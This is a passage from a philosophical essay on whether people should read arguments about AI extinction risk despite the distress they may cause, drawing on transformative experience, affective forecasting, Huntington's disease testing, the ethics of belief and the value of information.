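All this advice could help people stop thinking about something that ought to concern them. Mowshowitz observes that many people deal with AI risk by compartmentalizing it and living as if it didn't exist. He considers this much better than ruining their finances or despairing, but thinks they miss chances to improve their own lives and to help.

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) takes a stricter view. Its author has an infant daughter and doesn't know whether she will live to be a teenager. The guide discusses what to believe, pursue, pay attention to and feel. The author won't take comfort merely from having a chance of survival, and rejects any approach that depends on not thinking about the danger. The author suggests that someone who believes in the catastrophe but never thinks about it may be no better off than someone who doesn't believe in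 it.

But the author doesn't try to keep the danger in mind at every moment either, so most of the advice above is compatible with this approach. People who cope well can still think about the danger when they have a reason to. A woman who reads a summary of AI news every Sunday, changes her estimate when the evidence changes, and then goes out with friends isn't avoiding the subject, as she would be if she had skipped the summary for a year because it upset her.

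Thinking about AI all the time can be a form of avoidance too. Greenberg points out that people often open social media to escape another problem, and Valentine suspects that people argue about AI for the same reason. A man who reads about AI for three hours every night may be putting off deciding whether to change jobs.

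## Can a person judge these costs before holding the belief?

Imagining some of the biggest changes in life beforehand may not show a person how they would affect her. This may be a problem for someone who has heard that fear of AI keeps people awake at night and tries to imagine how holding the belief would feel before she reads the arguments.

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks you to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire. One painless bite would give you immortality, great strength and new senses. Modern vampires drink only the blood of farm animals. All your friends have already accepted and say they would never go back, but when you ask what it is like, they tell you you have to be a vampire to know.

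A vampire's bite would be epistemically transformative because it would teach you what being a vampire is like, which you could learn in no other way. On a smaller scale, tasting durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit, teaches you what it tastes like. The bite would also be personally transformative because it would change what you care about most. Paul calls an experience transformative if it is transformative in both ways.

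People often make big decisions by picturing themselves in each possible future and choosing the one they like best. You can't do that with the offer to become a vampire, because you don't know how the new life would feel and so can't put a value on it. Even if you guessed the feeling correctly, you wouldn't know how much your future self would like it. The enthusiasm of friends who have become vampires is hard to interpret too, because they now have the tastes of vampires.

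Paul accepts that friends and statistics can tell you something. You could even ignore your imagination and go by how people in general respond, but she thinks this leaves out what you most want to know, which is what the new life would be like for you. She proposes asking instead whether you want to discover who you would become. Bykvist (2015), in a review of the book also titled *Transformative Experience*, explains that the discovery must be worth something to you whether the new life turns out good or bad. This would be an odd reason to read about AI, because few people want to find out what dread is like, even if many want to know how likely a catastrophe is.

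### Reading, believing and changing one's life

Reading an argument that AI may kill everyone usually meets neither of Paul's conditions. Most adults have read alarming articles before, and a few hours of reading rarely change what anyone values. Most readers can expect to lose an evening and perhaps some sleep, though one forum user spent weeks in a daze after a single bleak essay.

It is much harder to predict where the reading will lead. People can't choose a belief as they could choose to accept a vampire's bite, so a reader is only taking a chance on being convinced. The change can also be slow. *Expanding transformative experience* (Carel and Kidd, 2019) argues that many transformative experiences build up gradually. The man in London whose dread took years to develop would not have seemed to be making a momentous decision on any one evening.

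Raising one's estimate needn't be transformative either. A man who moves from 5% to 40% on a questionnaire and then forgets about it has changed only an opinion. If he adopts the belief, he may learn what it is like to live with the thought that he and his children could well be killed. That would meet the epistemic condition if he had never experienced anything similar, but critics of Paul say people often have experienced something similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling teaches a person something about being a parent. Paul replies that parenthood may then not be transformative for that person. By the same reasoning, a woman who has lived through cancer or a war can probably guess better than a healthy 20-year-old how a high estimate would feel.

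A new belief can also change what someone values, as religious conversion often does, or it can change only their plans. Someone who stops paying into a pension because they expect to die before retirement may still want a comfortable old age as much as ever. In that case, the only thing the person can't know beforehand is how holding the belief will feel, and they can use their present values to judge its other effects.

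Reorganising one's life around the belief is the change most likely to meet both conditions. A student who leaves her degree, moves to the San Francisco Bay Area and spends her evenings with people who fear extinction has never lived like that before, and her new friends may change what she admires and wants. Yet she can learn about many of the drawbacks in advance by checking the pay, the length of the contracts and the share of applicants who are turned away. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin makes a similar point about parenthood. People know that babies bring lost sleep and less money, and many already know how both feel. The student can also try the new life for three months before giving up the old one, which isn't possible in the vampire example.

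A person can also ask people who already hold the belief, but their testimony can give her odds at best, because people who look into AI risk have reported dread, excitement and hardly any feeling at all. Testimony is more useful when everyone reports a good experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. A person could reasonably look inside without knowing what she would see.

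The odds for a group may not apply to a particular person. The philosopher Sarah Moss imagines that half of the people who give birth find it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided whether to have one can't take 50% as her own chance. Spencer Greenberg's survey respondents worked on large global problems for a living, so an accountant who reads about AI at weekends can't assume that their rate of hopelessness or depression applies to her.

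### How well people predict their feelings

Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings "affective forecasting". In a typical study, some people predict how happy they will be after an event, and others report how happy they are after it. If the first group expects to score 3 on a nine-point happiness scale and the second group reports 5, people have overestimated how bad the event would make them feel.

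People often overestimate how long a bad event will make them feel bad. Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues (1998) found this in all six studies in *Immune neglect*, which covered events such as the end of a romance, an electoral defeat and a failure to get tenure (a permanent academic post). The researchers think people have a "psychological immune system", a set of mental habits that make bad events less painful, and don't take it into account because they are mostly unaware of it. For instance, a rejected job applicant may soon decide that the company was a poor place to work.

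Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe another cause, which they call focalism. People who imagine a future event focus on it and overlook the other things that will occupy them. A woman who imagines putting the risk at 50% may picture herself lying awake thinking about it. She is less likely to picture the deadline, the dentist appointment and the friend's wedding that would also be on her mind. The man who compared his fear to crossing a glass bridge spent most of his time thinking about other things.

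These findings suggest that people who haven't yet formed a high estimate will expect it to hurt for longer than it does. But *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, a 2024 study, calls it too simple to say that people generally overestimate their future feelings, because some researchers have found that people predict them accurately and others that people underestimate them.

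There are also reasons for doubt specific to AI. Most of the events in the 1998 research were over once they had happened. A rejected applicant can come to accept the decision, but someone who fears AI is waiting for something that may still happen, and each new model may bring the fear back. Mild distress can also last longer than intense distress, which the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists as the "region-beta paradox". One proposed explanation is that people act to relieve severe distress but put up with milder forms. The chronic, low-grade alarm that therapists describe in people who work on existential risk could therefore last for years, and someone who worries only about a breakdown might not prepare for it.

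Paul's theory suggests that people should be especially bad at forecasting how transformative experiences will affect them. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested this by comparing studies of events they classed as transformative, such as serious illness, with studies of ordinary ones, such as football games. People predicted their happiness about equally badly for both. If so, a person thinking about AI risk has no more reason to distrust her imagination than she would when predicting how an ordinary event will affect her.

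Paul could reply that a happiness score misses much of what she means by the value of an experience. She thinks some experiences are worth having for what they reveal, even if they make a person less happy. Mathony and Messerli also assume that the two kinds of event differ in no other way that affects forecasts. If people think harder about a serious illness than about a football game, for example, the extra thought could hide a difficulty in imagining the illness.

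### People who chose to learn about a fatal disease

Huntington's disease is a closer comparison than a lost election. This inherited, fatal brain disease gradually impairs movement, thought and mood. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and a blood test can show years in advance, with near certainty, whether a person will develop the disease. No approved treatment slows it yet, although HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that American regulators are considering one.

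Before testing began, many people feared that bad results would lead to suicides. *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide, Suicide Attempts*, published in 1999, collected reports from testing centres on 4,527 people who had taken a predictive test. Forty-four (0.97%) had killed themselves, attempted suicide or been hospitalised for psychiatric reasons. The five who died already had signs of the disease, which can itself cause depression. Recent psychiatric illness and unemployment were associated with a higher risk.

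The 0.97% includes people who had received good news. If half had received bad news and all 44 crises had occurred among them, the rate in that half would be only about 2%. But bad news does seem to make a crisis more likely. Of the 13 people who had a crisis within a year of the test while still free of symptoms, 11 had learned that their risk was higher. The centres may also have missed some crises.

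Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues used questionnaires to measure ordinary distress in 135 Canadians before testing and again 7 to 10 days, six months and a year later (*The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, 1992).

| Result | People | Change after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 58 | Less distress than before at every follow-up |
| Higher risk | 37 | No significant change at any follow-up, and small declines in distress and depression over the year |
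| No change in risk | 40 | Lower wellbeing than before at every follow-up |

After a year, even the people with bad news were less depressed than those whose risk hadn't changed. But the bad-news group had only 37 people, so Wiggins and colleagues could have missed a moderate harm to some of them. Questionnaires can also miss harms. *Living with Risk, Aging with Uncertainty* (Mariano Juárez, 2025) reviewed 22 publications, many based on interviews, and found that people who learn they carry the gene may grieve in advance, lose their sense of who they are and constantly check their bodies for symptoms, all of which can happen without the person ever going to hospital.

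Most people at risk of Huntington's disease don't take the predictive test. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, estimated that 17.4% of people in the UK with a 50% risk took it between 1994 and 2014. Among those whose reasons the clinics recorded, 70.5% wanted to reduce uncertainty and 57.7% wanted to plan. *Huntington's disease*, a 2024 guide for doctors, attributes the low uptake mainly to the lack of treatment. Some people also fear the result, live far from a clinic or don't know that a relative has the disease, so not everyone in the other 83% decided against knowing.

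The people who take the test are therefore probably better able to cope than those who don't. Clinics also prepare them. Doheny, Dimond and colleagues (2026), in *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, observed consultations with 15 patients in England and Wales. They argue that a patient who asks for the test is also vouching that they will cope with bad news, and the counsellors probe whether they will. These patients may predict their own reactions quite well, but we can't tell, because nobody knows how the people who stayed away would have reacted. Someone who comes across a frightening essay about AI has had no counselling and hasn't vouched that they will cope.

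### A gene is not a forecast

The comparison with Huntington's testing is weakest on uncertainty. A Huntington's result settles whether the person will get the disease, which may be why some people feel better afterwards, whether the news is good or bad. A woman whose estimate of AI risk rises from 2% to 40% has become much less sure of what will happen. In that respect she may be more like the Canadians whose risk didn't change, who fared worst.

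The earliest Huntington's tests gave only odds, which makes them seem more like an AI risk estimate than the later, definitive tests. *A Worldwide Assessment* found that crises were about as common after the early tests as after the definitive ones, though with only 44 crises a difference would have been hard to detect. But many clinics treated an early test as uninformative unless it made one answer at least 96% likely (Wexler 1992, *The Tiresias Complex*), so the odds they reported left little doubt. Even so, some people at risk thought it futile to suffer over a result that wasn't final.

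*Exploring mutation carriers’ preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions* points out that people who test positive for a disease mutation still don't know when symptoms will start or how fast they will progress. CancerNetwork's *How People Respond to Gene Testing for Adult Onset Disorders* reports that people who tested positive generally reacted worse if they were closer to the age at which they could expect symptoms. If fear of AI works similarly, someone who expects a catastrophe in three years may suffer more than someone who expects it in thirty, even if both put the risk at 50%.

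Unlike the danger from a gene, the danger from AI is also shared. A carrier can expect many friends to outlive her and can plan for the people she leaves behind. A person who fears AI may not have that consolation, and relatives who would never dispute a laboratory result may tell her she is being silly. But she is no unluckier than anyone else, and other people have the same reason to want the problem solved.

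Finally, a carrier of the Huntington's gene has one piece of news to get used to, while a person who follows AI may have to adjust again after each new model or resignation at an AI company. But she may also read something that lowers her estimate, and she may be able to help reduce the danger. Some of these differences may make a high estimate of AI risk easier to live with than a positive Huntington's test, and others may make it harder, so the low rate of crises after Huntington's tests is at most weak evidence that adopting such an estimate is safe.

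### When the earlier and later selves disagree

Suppose a landscape gardener of 30 is happy, has a partner and wants two children. At 35 she puts the risk from AI at 50%, works on AI policy for sixty hours a week, sleeps badly and is single. She says it has been worth it, but at 30 she would have been appalled.

The older woman accepts that the bad nights are a harm, but she thinks she got something more important in return. Some of her disagreement with her younger self may also be about facts. If the younger woman, at 30, would have chosen the same life on learning that the risk really was 50%, the two share the same values and differ only in their beliefs. The problem Paul describes arises if the younger woman would still have refused.

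The younger woman can say that the decision is hers to make, and that the older woman's approval proves very little. Vampires would also approve of being vampires, and members of a cult would be content if it had changed their values thoroughly enough. She may not even regard the older woman as herself. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he ever loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, so the happiness of the old landowner would not console him.

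The older woman can say that she, unlike her younger self, has lived both lives. She is also the person who has to live with the result. If good arguments changed her values, the change may be an improvement in a way that one caused by a bite or a cult is not. Her younger self may not have thought much about people outside her own circle. This defence depends on the arguments being good and on her new values following from them, and her satisfaction can't establish either. She may also remember the old life as emptier than it was, because that makes the loss easier to bear.

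The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes counting both selves' ratings. Suppose the younger woman rates the new life 20 points worse than the old one and the older woman rates it 10 points better. If their ratings count equally, the new life averages 5 points worse. The two lives score the same only if the older woman's rating counts twice as much as the younger woman's.

Before the change, the gardener must also allow for the chance that her values will stay the same and she will live the new life with her old opinion of it. If that chance is 50%, her older self's expected rating is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5. Even if that rating counts twice as much, the new life is 10 points worse overall.

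Paul objects that this method treats a person's future self like somebody else whose wishes she has to accommodate. The method also assumes that ten points mean the same to both women, which is hard to check after their values have changed. And the arithmetic doesn't determine how much weight the gardener should give each self, which is what the two selves disagree about.

People who receive life-changing news often don't regret learning it. In the 1980s, a researcher named Brandt, studying Huntington's testing at Johns Hopkins University, routinely asked people afterwards whether they were sorry they had taken the test. None of them was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Test Identifies Those at Risk of Nerve Disease*. But they already wanted to know when they took the test, so their answers don't show that their values had changed. People who are glad to have confronted AI risk are also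 easier to find than those who regretted it and moved on.

The woman's judgment at 35 may not be final either. If she decides at 45 that the risk was never above 2%, she might be grateful for the friends she made and the sense of purpose, or she might think mostly about the children she didn't have. Pettigrew's method would also count her view at 45, but the gardener has no way to learn it at 30.

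## Is expected distress a good reason not to examine the arguments?

The gardener might decide at 30 not to read the arguments about AI risk because she expects them to make her miserable. The size of the risk doesn't depend on how she feels, so the distress she expects gives her no reason to think the risk is low. It may still give her a reason to spend her evenings on something else.

People can easily slide from finding AI risk too distressing to think about to believing that the risk isn't real. A man might tell his wife on Monday that he can't bear to think about AI and, without learning anything more about it, tell colleagues by Friday that it's all hype.

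### Comfortable beliefs

The English mathematician William Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), describes a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. His doubts about the ship make him unhappy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that it has survived many voyages and that Providence will protect the families on board. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

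Clifford holds the shipowner responsible for the deaths because he acquired his belief by stifling his doubts. In Clifford's view, the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since he still had no right to the belief. Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence. Philosophers call the view that beliefs should follow the evidence "evidentialism".

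Clifford applies his rule to everyone, including the labourer in the village alehouse, because people pass their beliefs on. He condemns anyone who protects a belief by avoiding books and company that might disturb it. He also says that a man too busy to study a question should have no time to believe an answer to it.

That answer leaves the gardener some room not to examine the arguments. Clifford's rule lets her have no opinion on whether AI is safe, though she may not believe that it is safe without investigating. Unlike the shipowner, she isn't putting other people in danger. He talked himself into believing his ship was sound and sent people to sea in it without inspecting it, which would have been wrong even if he had admitted that he didn't know whether it was sound.

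In *The Will to Believe*, the American philosopher William James criticized Clifford for being too afraid of being wrong. He argued that people may let their hopes and fears decide a question when the intellect can't settle it, both answers seem possible to them, they can't avoid choosing, and the choice is momentous, like a one-time invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole. James thought that religious faith met these conditions.

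The risk from AI may well meet the first three conditions. The gardener has to plan around some assumption about the future, even if she never thinks about it. But evidence about how AI systems behave and how well researchers can control them is relevant to the last condition, even if it doesn't give an exact number. Someone who hasn't looked at that evidence has no basis for saying that it can't help.

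Another of James's arguments fits AI better. A few robbers can loot a whole train, he writes, because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If the passengers trusted one another to resist together, nobody would try to rob a train. Trusting other people to cooperate can therefore help make them cooperate. This might entitle someone to be a little more confident than the evidence supports that companies and governments can agree to slow down. But she doesn't have to avoid the arguments to have that confidence.

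In *No Exception for Belief*, Rinard (2017) goes further than James. She imagines a machine with three buttons. One takes you to a rainforest in Costa Rica, one plays music you love, and one makes you believe in an afterlife despite strong evidence against it. All three can be expected to make you happier. Most people would call it rational to visit the rainforest and listen to the music, but not to hold the belief. Rinard thinks the belief can be rational too. Under her principle of Equal Treatment, holding a belief is rational by the same standard as wearing a raincoat. If people should wear raincoats when doing so has the best expected results, they should choose beliefs in the same way.

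The gardener's peace of mind could then count directly in favour of believing that AI is safe. But Rinard doesn't think that people usually benefit from comforting mistakes. They need true beliefs to care for their children, plan for retirement and work out what a crack in the basement means for the house. In her best example of a belief that goes beyond the evidence, a patient with a dangerous illness is more likely to survive if she believes she will. The gardener's optimism wouldn't make AI safer, so comfort alone would have to justify it.

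Rinard says that evidentialists treat belief as a special case, and Singh replies in *Evidentialism Doesn't Make an Exception for Belief* that they don't. The gardener doesn't need to settle that dispute, because she has no button to press. She can protect a comfortable belief only by avoiding articles and conversations, which is an action.

### Looking into something is an action

Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, quotes an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick in which a mother hears evidence in court that convinces everyone else that her son committed a grave crime. Believing he was guilty would make her miserable for the rest of her life. An evidentialist would say that the evidence supports his guilt regardless of how she feels about it.

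But if she had stayed at home during the trial, she couldn't have responded badly to evidence she had never heard. Whether she should have attended depends on practical questions, such as whether she could have helped her son or his victim, and how much attending would have hurt her.

Falbo argues that the norms of inquiry are practical in this way. Hungry people are worse at finding things out, but we don't expect a theory of knowledge to include advice about eating. David Thorstad, the philosopher who has raised his savings slightly because of AI, takes a similar view. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his book on the subject, he argues that the special standards for rational belief don't apply to inquiry. People inquire for many reasons, as when they check the weather before a picnic.

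Friedman disagrees in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, because she thinks the standards for belief and for inquiry are the same. One of her principles is that anyone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to take the necessary means. Christoph Kelp, whom Falbo also discusses, compares inquiry to chess. Each has its own rules and a built-in aim, which is knowledge for inquiry and checkmate for chess. Neither idea requires the gardener to start inquiring, because Friedman's principle applies only to people who want the answer, and the rules of chess don't require anyone to play.

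Even an evidentialist can therefore let the gardener count her expected misery when she decides whether to read the arguments. But the gardener must also count all the other effects of her decision, including those on other people.

### Does owning up to it make it worse?

A saying by the American philosopher and psychologist Eugene Gendlin is popular on forums where people discuss AI risk. The version in *Litany of Gendlin*, by Gyrodiot, Grognor and bjr, begins "What is true is already so. Owning up to it doesn't make it worse." It ends with the claim that people can stand what is true because they are already enduring it.

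This is correct about the danger. If there is a 30% chance of catastrophe, the gardener doesn't increase that chance by reading about it. Acknowledging a danger can even reduce it, as it would have for the emigrants if the shipowner had inspected his ship.

The Litany of Gendlin includes the claim that owning up to the truth doesn't make it worse. That is false about distress, since someone might sleep well tonight and badly after reading the arguments. In the forum thread *the spirit of the Litany of Gendlin is basically false?*, someone who values the saying defended it by arguing that owning up doesn't make the true thing worse, but "It might make things worse". The defence works, but it gives up much of the comfort that people want from the saying.

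The line about endurance suits Gendlin's subject better than it suits AI. According to *Talk:Litany of Gendlin* (2011), the words first appeared as prose in his book *Focusing*. The book teaches people to attend to what they already feel. A man who admits to himself that he is grieving was already grieving. The gardener already lives with whatever danger there is, but she isn't yet enduring the catastrophe or the fear of it.

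### Why free information usually helps

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free evidence never lowers a person's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) points out that Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note, and finds another early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

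Suppose the gardener puts the risk of catastrophe at 30%. Keeping her present plans is worth 10 points to her if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is. Changing them is worth 4 points without a catastrophe and 8 with one. She thinks reading the arguments has a 40% chance of raising her estimate to 60% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 10%.

| | Estimate rises to 60% | Estimate falls to 10% | Average |
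|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her plans whatever happens | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Changes her plans whatever happens | 6.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Reads, then picks the better plan | 6.4 | 9 | 7.96 |

The 4 in the first row, for example, is a 40% chance of 10 points. Without reading, she has to choose one plan for both columns, and her best average is 7. If she reads first, she can pick the better plan in each column, which raises the average to 7.96. Economists call the difference of 0.96 the value of information.

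The general proof works in the same way. Let *P*(*k*) be the chance that she learns *k*, and let *V*(*a*, *k*) be the expected value of plan *a* once she has learned it. If she chooses without reading, she gets:

the largest value, over all plans *a*, of Σ *P*(*k*) × *V*(*a*, *k*)

If she reads first, she gets:

Σ *P*(*k*) × (the largest value of *V*(*a*, *k*) over all plans *a*)

Whatever she learns, she can still choose the plan she would have chosen without reading, so the best plan in each case is at least as good as that one. Multiplying by the probabilities and adding up preserves this order, so the second sum is never smaller than the first. The two are equal if nothing she could learn would lead her to a better plan.

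Good assumed that evidence takes no money or effort to get, and that a person will revise her estimate correctly and then choose the best plan. He also assumed that learning something doesn't change how good any outcome is for her. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* shows how that last assumption can fail. Suppose you are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and you prefer the novel because you like suspense. Before you choose, someone offers you a free summary of the novel's plot. You would rather not see it, because it would spoil the novel and leave you with the biography.

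Schwarz explains that learning who the villain is also puts you in the state of knowing it, and that state ruins the book. The philosopher Gregory Wheeler describes a traditional view among decision theorists that purported exceptions to Good's principle are cases in which learning has a hidden downside. If so, the remedy is to include the downside and redo the calculation.

### When learning hurts

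In *Information Avoidance*, the economists Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) reviewed evidence that people's wellbeing can depend directly on what they believe, regardless of whether it is true or what they do about it. This gives them an incentive to avoid information even when it is useful and free. In a Carnegie Mellon University article about the review, Shilo Rea gives the examples of dieters who would rather not know how many calories are in a dessert and people at high risk of a disease who avoid screening.

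It is often hard to tell when someone is avoiding information. A woman who skips an expensive medical test may be short of money, afraid of the result, or both, and she may not know which. Examining the arguments about AI takes little except time, but someone who says they are too busy to do it may also be afraid of what they would find.

If an estimate of 60% would cause the gardener 3 points of distress, reading the arguments would cause her an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points. That is more than the 0.96 points she would gain from better plans, so by her own standards she should not read the arguments.

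But a person who suffers from her beliefs may have no reason to expect that reading the arguments will make her suffer more. Suppose the gardener's distress is proportional to her estimate, with one point of distress for every ten percentage points. At her current estimate of 30%, she already suffers 3 points. If reading has a 40% chance of raising her distress to 6 points and a 60% chance of lowering it to 1, her expected distress is still 3.

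Expected distress counts against examining the arguments only if bad news would hurt more than good news would help, after allowing for how likely each is. This is probably common among people who say they accept a risk but don't really believe in it. A man who says "30%" when asked, and never thinks about it, isn't afraid, so good news wouldn't relieve him, but bad news might frighten him. Someone who already lies awake worrying about headlines has more to gain from examining the arguments, because good news could relieve that worry.

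### A worked decision

A rough rule can bring these considerations together. The gardener should examine the arguments if:

*q*(*B* + *C* − *D*) + (1 − *q*)*R* > *k*

The values in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that the arguments convince her | 0.4 | What she thinks now, and how good the arguments are |
| *B* | Gain to herself from better choices | 10 | Which big decisions she still has to make |
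| *C* | Gain to other people | 5 | Her job, skills and influence |
| *D* | Distress if they convince her | 30 | Her temperament, the support she has, and how long the fear lasts |
| *R* | Relief if they don't | 5 | How worried she is already |
| *k* | Effort | 2 | Her spare time and how much she already knows |

If the arguments convince her, she and other people gain a total of 15 points but she loses 30, for a net loss of 15. There is a 40% chance of this, so it contributes −6 to the expected value. There is a 60% chance that they don't convince her and she gains 5 points of relief, which contributes +3. Subtracting 2 for the effort of reading gives −5, so not reading the arguments is the better choice.

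Now suppose she works for a member of a parliamentary committee on AI, and *C* is 40. The sum becomes 0.4 × 20 + 3 − 2 = +9, and she should read. If she cared half as much about strangers as about herself, she would count the 40 as 20, and the sum would still be +1. She should also read if *C* is still 5 but she has learned some coping methods that therapists recommend, so *D* falls to 10. The sum is then 0.4 × 5 + 3 − 2 = +3.

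The rule is crude because it treats her as either convinced or unconvinced, when most people end up somewhere in between. It also assumes her choices improve if the arguments convince her. If a bad argument persuades her to leave a career she loves, *B* is negative, and *C* is negative too if she then frightens other people for no reason. Even when the arguments are good, *B* is often small, because many life plans should change only a little as a person's estimate rises. A woman of 30 who hasn't decided about children probably has more to gain than a retired man who has already arranged his affairs.

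### Estimates that suit the person making them

Someone who doesn't want to read has a motive to exaggerate *D* and underestimate *C*. People also tend to overestimate how long bad news will hurt, though psychologists disagree about how general this is. The gardener can guard against both by finding the point at which her answer would change. With her other numbers unchanged, she should read if *D* is below 17.5. She only has to judge whether her distress would be above that, even if she can't tell whether it would be 25 or 35. She could also ask a friend who has seen her cope with bad news.

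People can also let what they want influence their estimate of *q*. A man may say that the arguments are obviously foolish and also that reading them would ruin his life. If the arguments are foolish, they probably won't convince him. At a *q* of 5%, a *D* of 30 contributes only 1.5 points of expected distress, compared with 12 points at 40%. He may still have better uses for his time, but expected distress isn't a good reason for him to avoid the arguments.

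The gardener's *q* of 40% also means that she should already take the risk seriously. Suppose that "convinced" means putting the risk at 60%, and that she trusts herself to be convinced only for good reasons. Even if every other result of a fair reading would bring her to zero, her current estimate should be at least 0.4 × 60% = 24%, and she should plan her life with that risk in mind whether or not she reads the arguments.

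Someone who avoids the arguments because she expects them to distress her can go from not having looked to believing there is no risk. If she doesn't read them, she should leave her estimate where it was. She can still take account of what she already knows, such as that many AI researchers see a real chance of extinction and others think it negligible, and pay a little less into her pension on that basis. But she shouldn't assure her sister that there is nothing to worry about.

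Clifford would doubt that she can keep this up. He thought that people who even want to believe one side of a question can't investigate it as fairly as people who are really in doubt. Five years of avoiding the subject might leave her less able to examine it when she has to.

Another objection is that nobody needs to choose between peace of mind and the truth. In *3 healthier ways to cope with criticism, disappointment and defeat*, an extract from her book *The Scout Mindset*, the writer Julia Galef (2021) makes a weaker claim, that people can "almost always" find a comforting thought that doesn't require self-deception. She is discussing everyday setbacks, such as a lost job or a bad date, and says it is especially hard to feel that things are basically all right when life is at stake.

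Foley, in *Julia Galef's "The Scout Mindset"*, also recounts the book's story of a castaway named Callahan, who had to decide whether to fish for food or save his strength. He had to be honest with himself, because a mistake might have killed him. Callahan's survival depended on what he did with the facts, but the gardener's depends mostly on what other people do.

Galef's advice could still help the gardener by lowering *D*. Galef once spent a week persuading herself that she didn't need to apologise to a friend, but after working out how she would apologise, she could admit that she should. Before reading the arguments, the gardener could likewise decide what she would do if they convinced her, such as giving some money to a group working on the problem and keeping her job.

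Choosing not to read something isn't self-deception. A woman who says "This may be a serious danger, and I've decided not to look into it this year" hasn't told herself anything false. Even if people could always cope without deceiving themselves, which is more than Galef claims, this woman would still need a reason to spend her time on AI.

### Who has a duty to look?

When a person is to blame for her ignorance, it is usually because she ought to have found out and could have. A doctor who harms a patient because he never opened a safety notice can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't know, or that safety notices make him anxious. How much a person ought to find out depends on how many people she could harm or protect, how easily she could learn what she needs, and whether anyone else will do it for her.

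An engineer who helps decide whether an AI model is safe to release is in much the same position as the shipowner. Other people bear most of the danger, few of them agreed to it, and they can't inspect the model themselves. His distress hardly matters beside that. If he finds the subject unbearable, he should hand the decision to someone who can face it, or leave the job, rather than decide without examining the arguments. It isn't much of an excuse that a rival would release something worse, since he can't know whether that justifies releasing his own model until he has looked at its dangers. A receptionist at the same company is much less responsible because she has no part in the decision.

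A legislator who votes on AI accepted a duty to inquire into it when she took office. She also votes on hospitals, roads and defence, so she can't study every subject in depth. She can have her staff read the arguments and summarise the best case on each side. But if she tells them to leave out anything upsetting, she is as responsible for her ignorance as if she had thrown the summary away.

People can also take on a duty to examine the arguments by speaking in public. Clifford describes an island where agitators accuse members of a religious minority of stealing children. A commission finds the accused innocent, on evidence the agitators could easily have obtained. In Clifford's view, the agitators would be just as much to blame if a later investigation proved them right. A columnist who hasn't read the arguments is in a similar position when calling fear of extinction a hoax or telling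 a million readers that they are about to die.

Parents owe their children a great deal, but they can seldom do much about this danger. A father who reads for a month and concludes that the risk is 40% will still have the same daily duties to his son, and if he becomes withdrawn and frightened, his son is worse off now. He has more reason to read if the answer could change a decision he is making, such as whether to have another child or take a job at an AI company. He may also find that he could help by campaigning with other parents, which would raise *C*, but he can learn that without studying the technical arguments.

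For a private citizen like the gardener, the usual reason for not reading the arguments is that one person makes very little difference. But everyone can say that, and if all voters ignored the subject, politicians would have little reason to deal with it. Not every voter has to study it in depth, though. A democracy needs enough people to understand AI, and others to understand pandemics, nuclear weapons and the water supply. Clifford demanded that everyone question everything they believe, which nobody has time to do. It is more reasonable to ask each citizen to do a fair share of this work and not to obstruct the people doing the rest. The gardener could do her share by learning about flooding, which she may understand better than most people.

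Someone in a mental health crisis has no duty to examine these arguments now. *D* could be enormous, and severe depression can make a bleak conclusion seem certain, so they might learn little about AI from the reading. A person who is thinking about suicide should contact a crisis line or the emergency services and leave the subject for later. Even the engineer has no duty to read in that condition, though somebody else must then take over his decisions about safety.

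### The right not to know

Medicine recognises a right not to know, which seems similar to wanting to avoid arguments about AI risk because they may be distressing. The Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine entitles people to know what doctors have learned about their health, but also requires respect for their wish not to be told. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease decline the test that would show whether they will get it, and few people think they are wrong to do so.

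The convention allows governments to restrict this right in order to protect public health or other people's rights. A woman may refuse to learn whether she will develop an untreatable disease at 50, but a surgeon who may have an infection he could pass to patients can't refuse a test and keep operating.

A carrier's test result is also mainly her own business, because it is mostly about her body and nobody else can use it to cure her, though it matters to her relatives too. The arguments about AI concern everyone, and what people conclude from them affects which laws they support, so the gardener can't claim that the subject is private.

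Someone who expects the arguments about AI risk to distress her can appeal to medicine's right not to know, which chiefly restrains the person who has the information. A friend who has just read something terrifying about AI should ask her before describing it over dinner, and should stop if she says no. But this right doesn't settle whether she ought to find out for herself. She also can't use it to make newspapers stop reporting on AI.

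### Later, less, or with someone else

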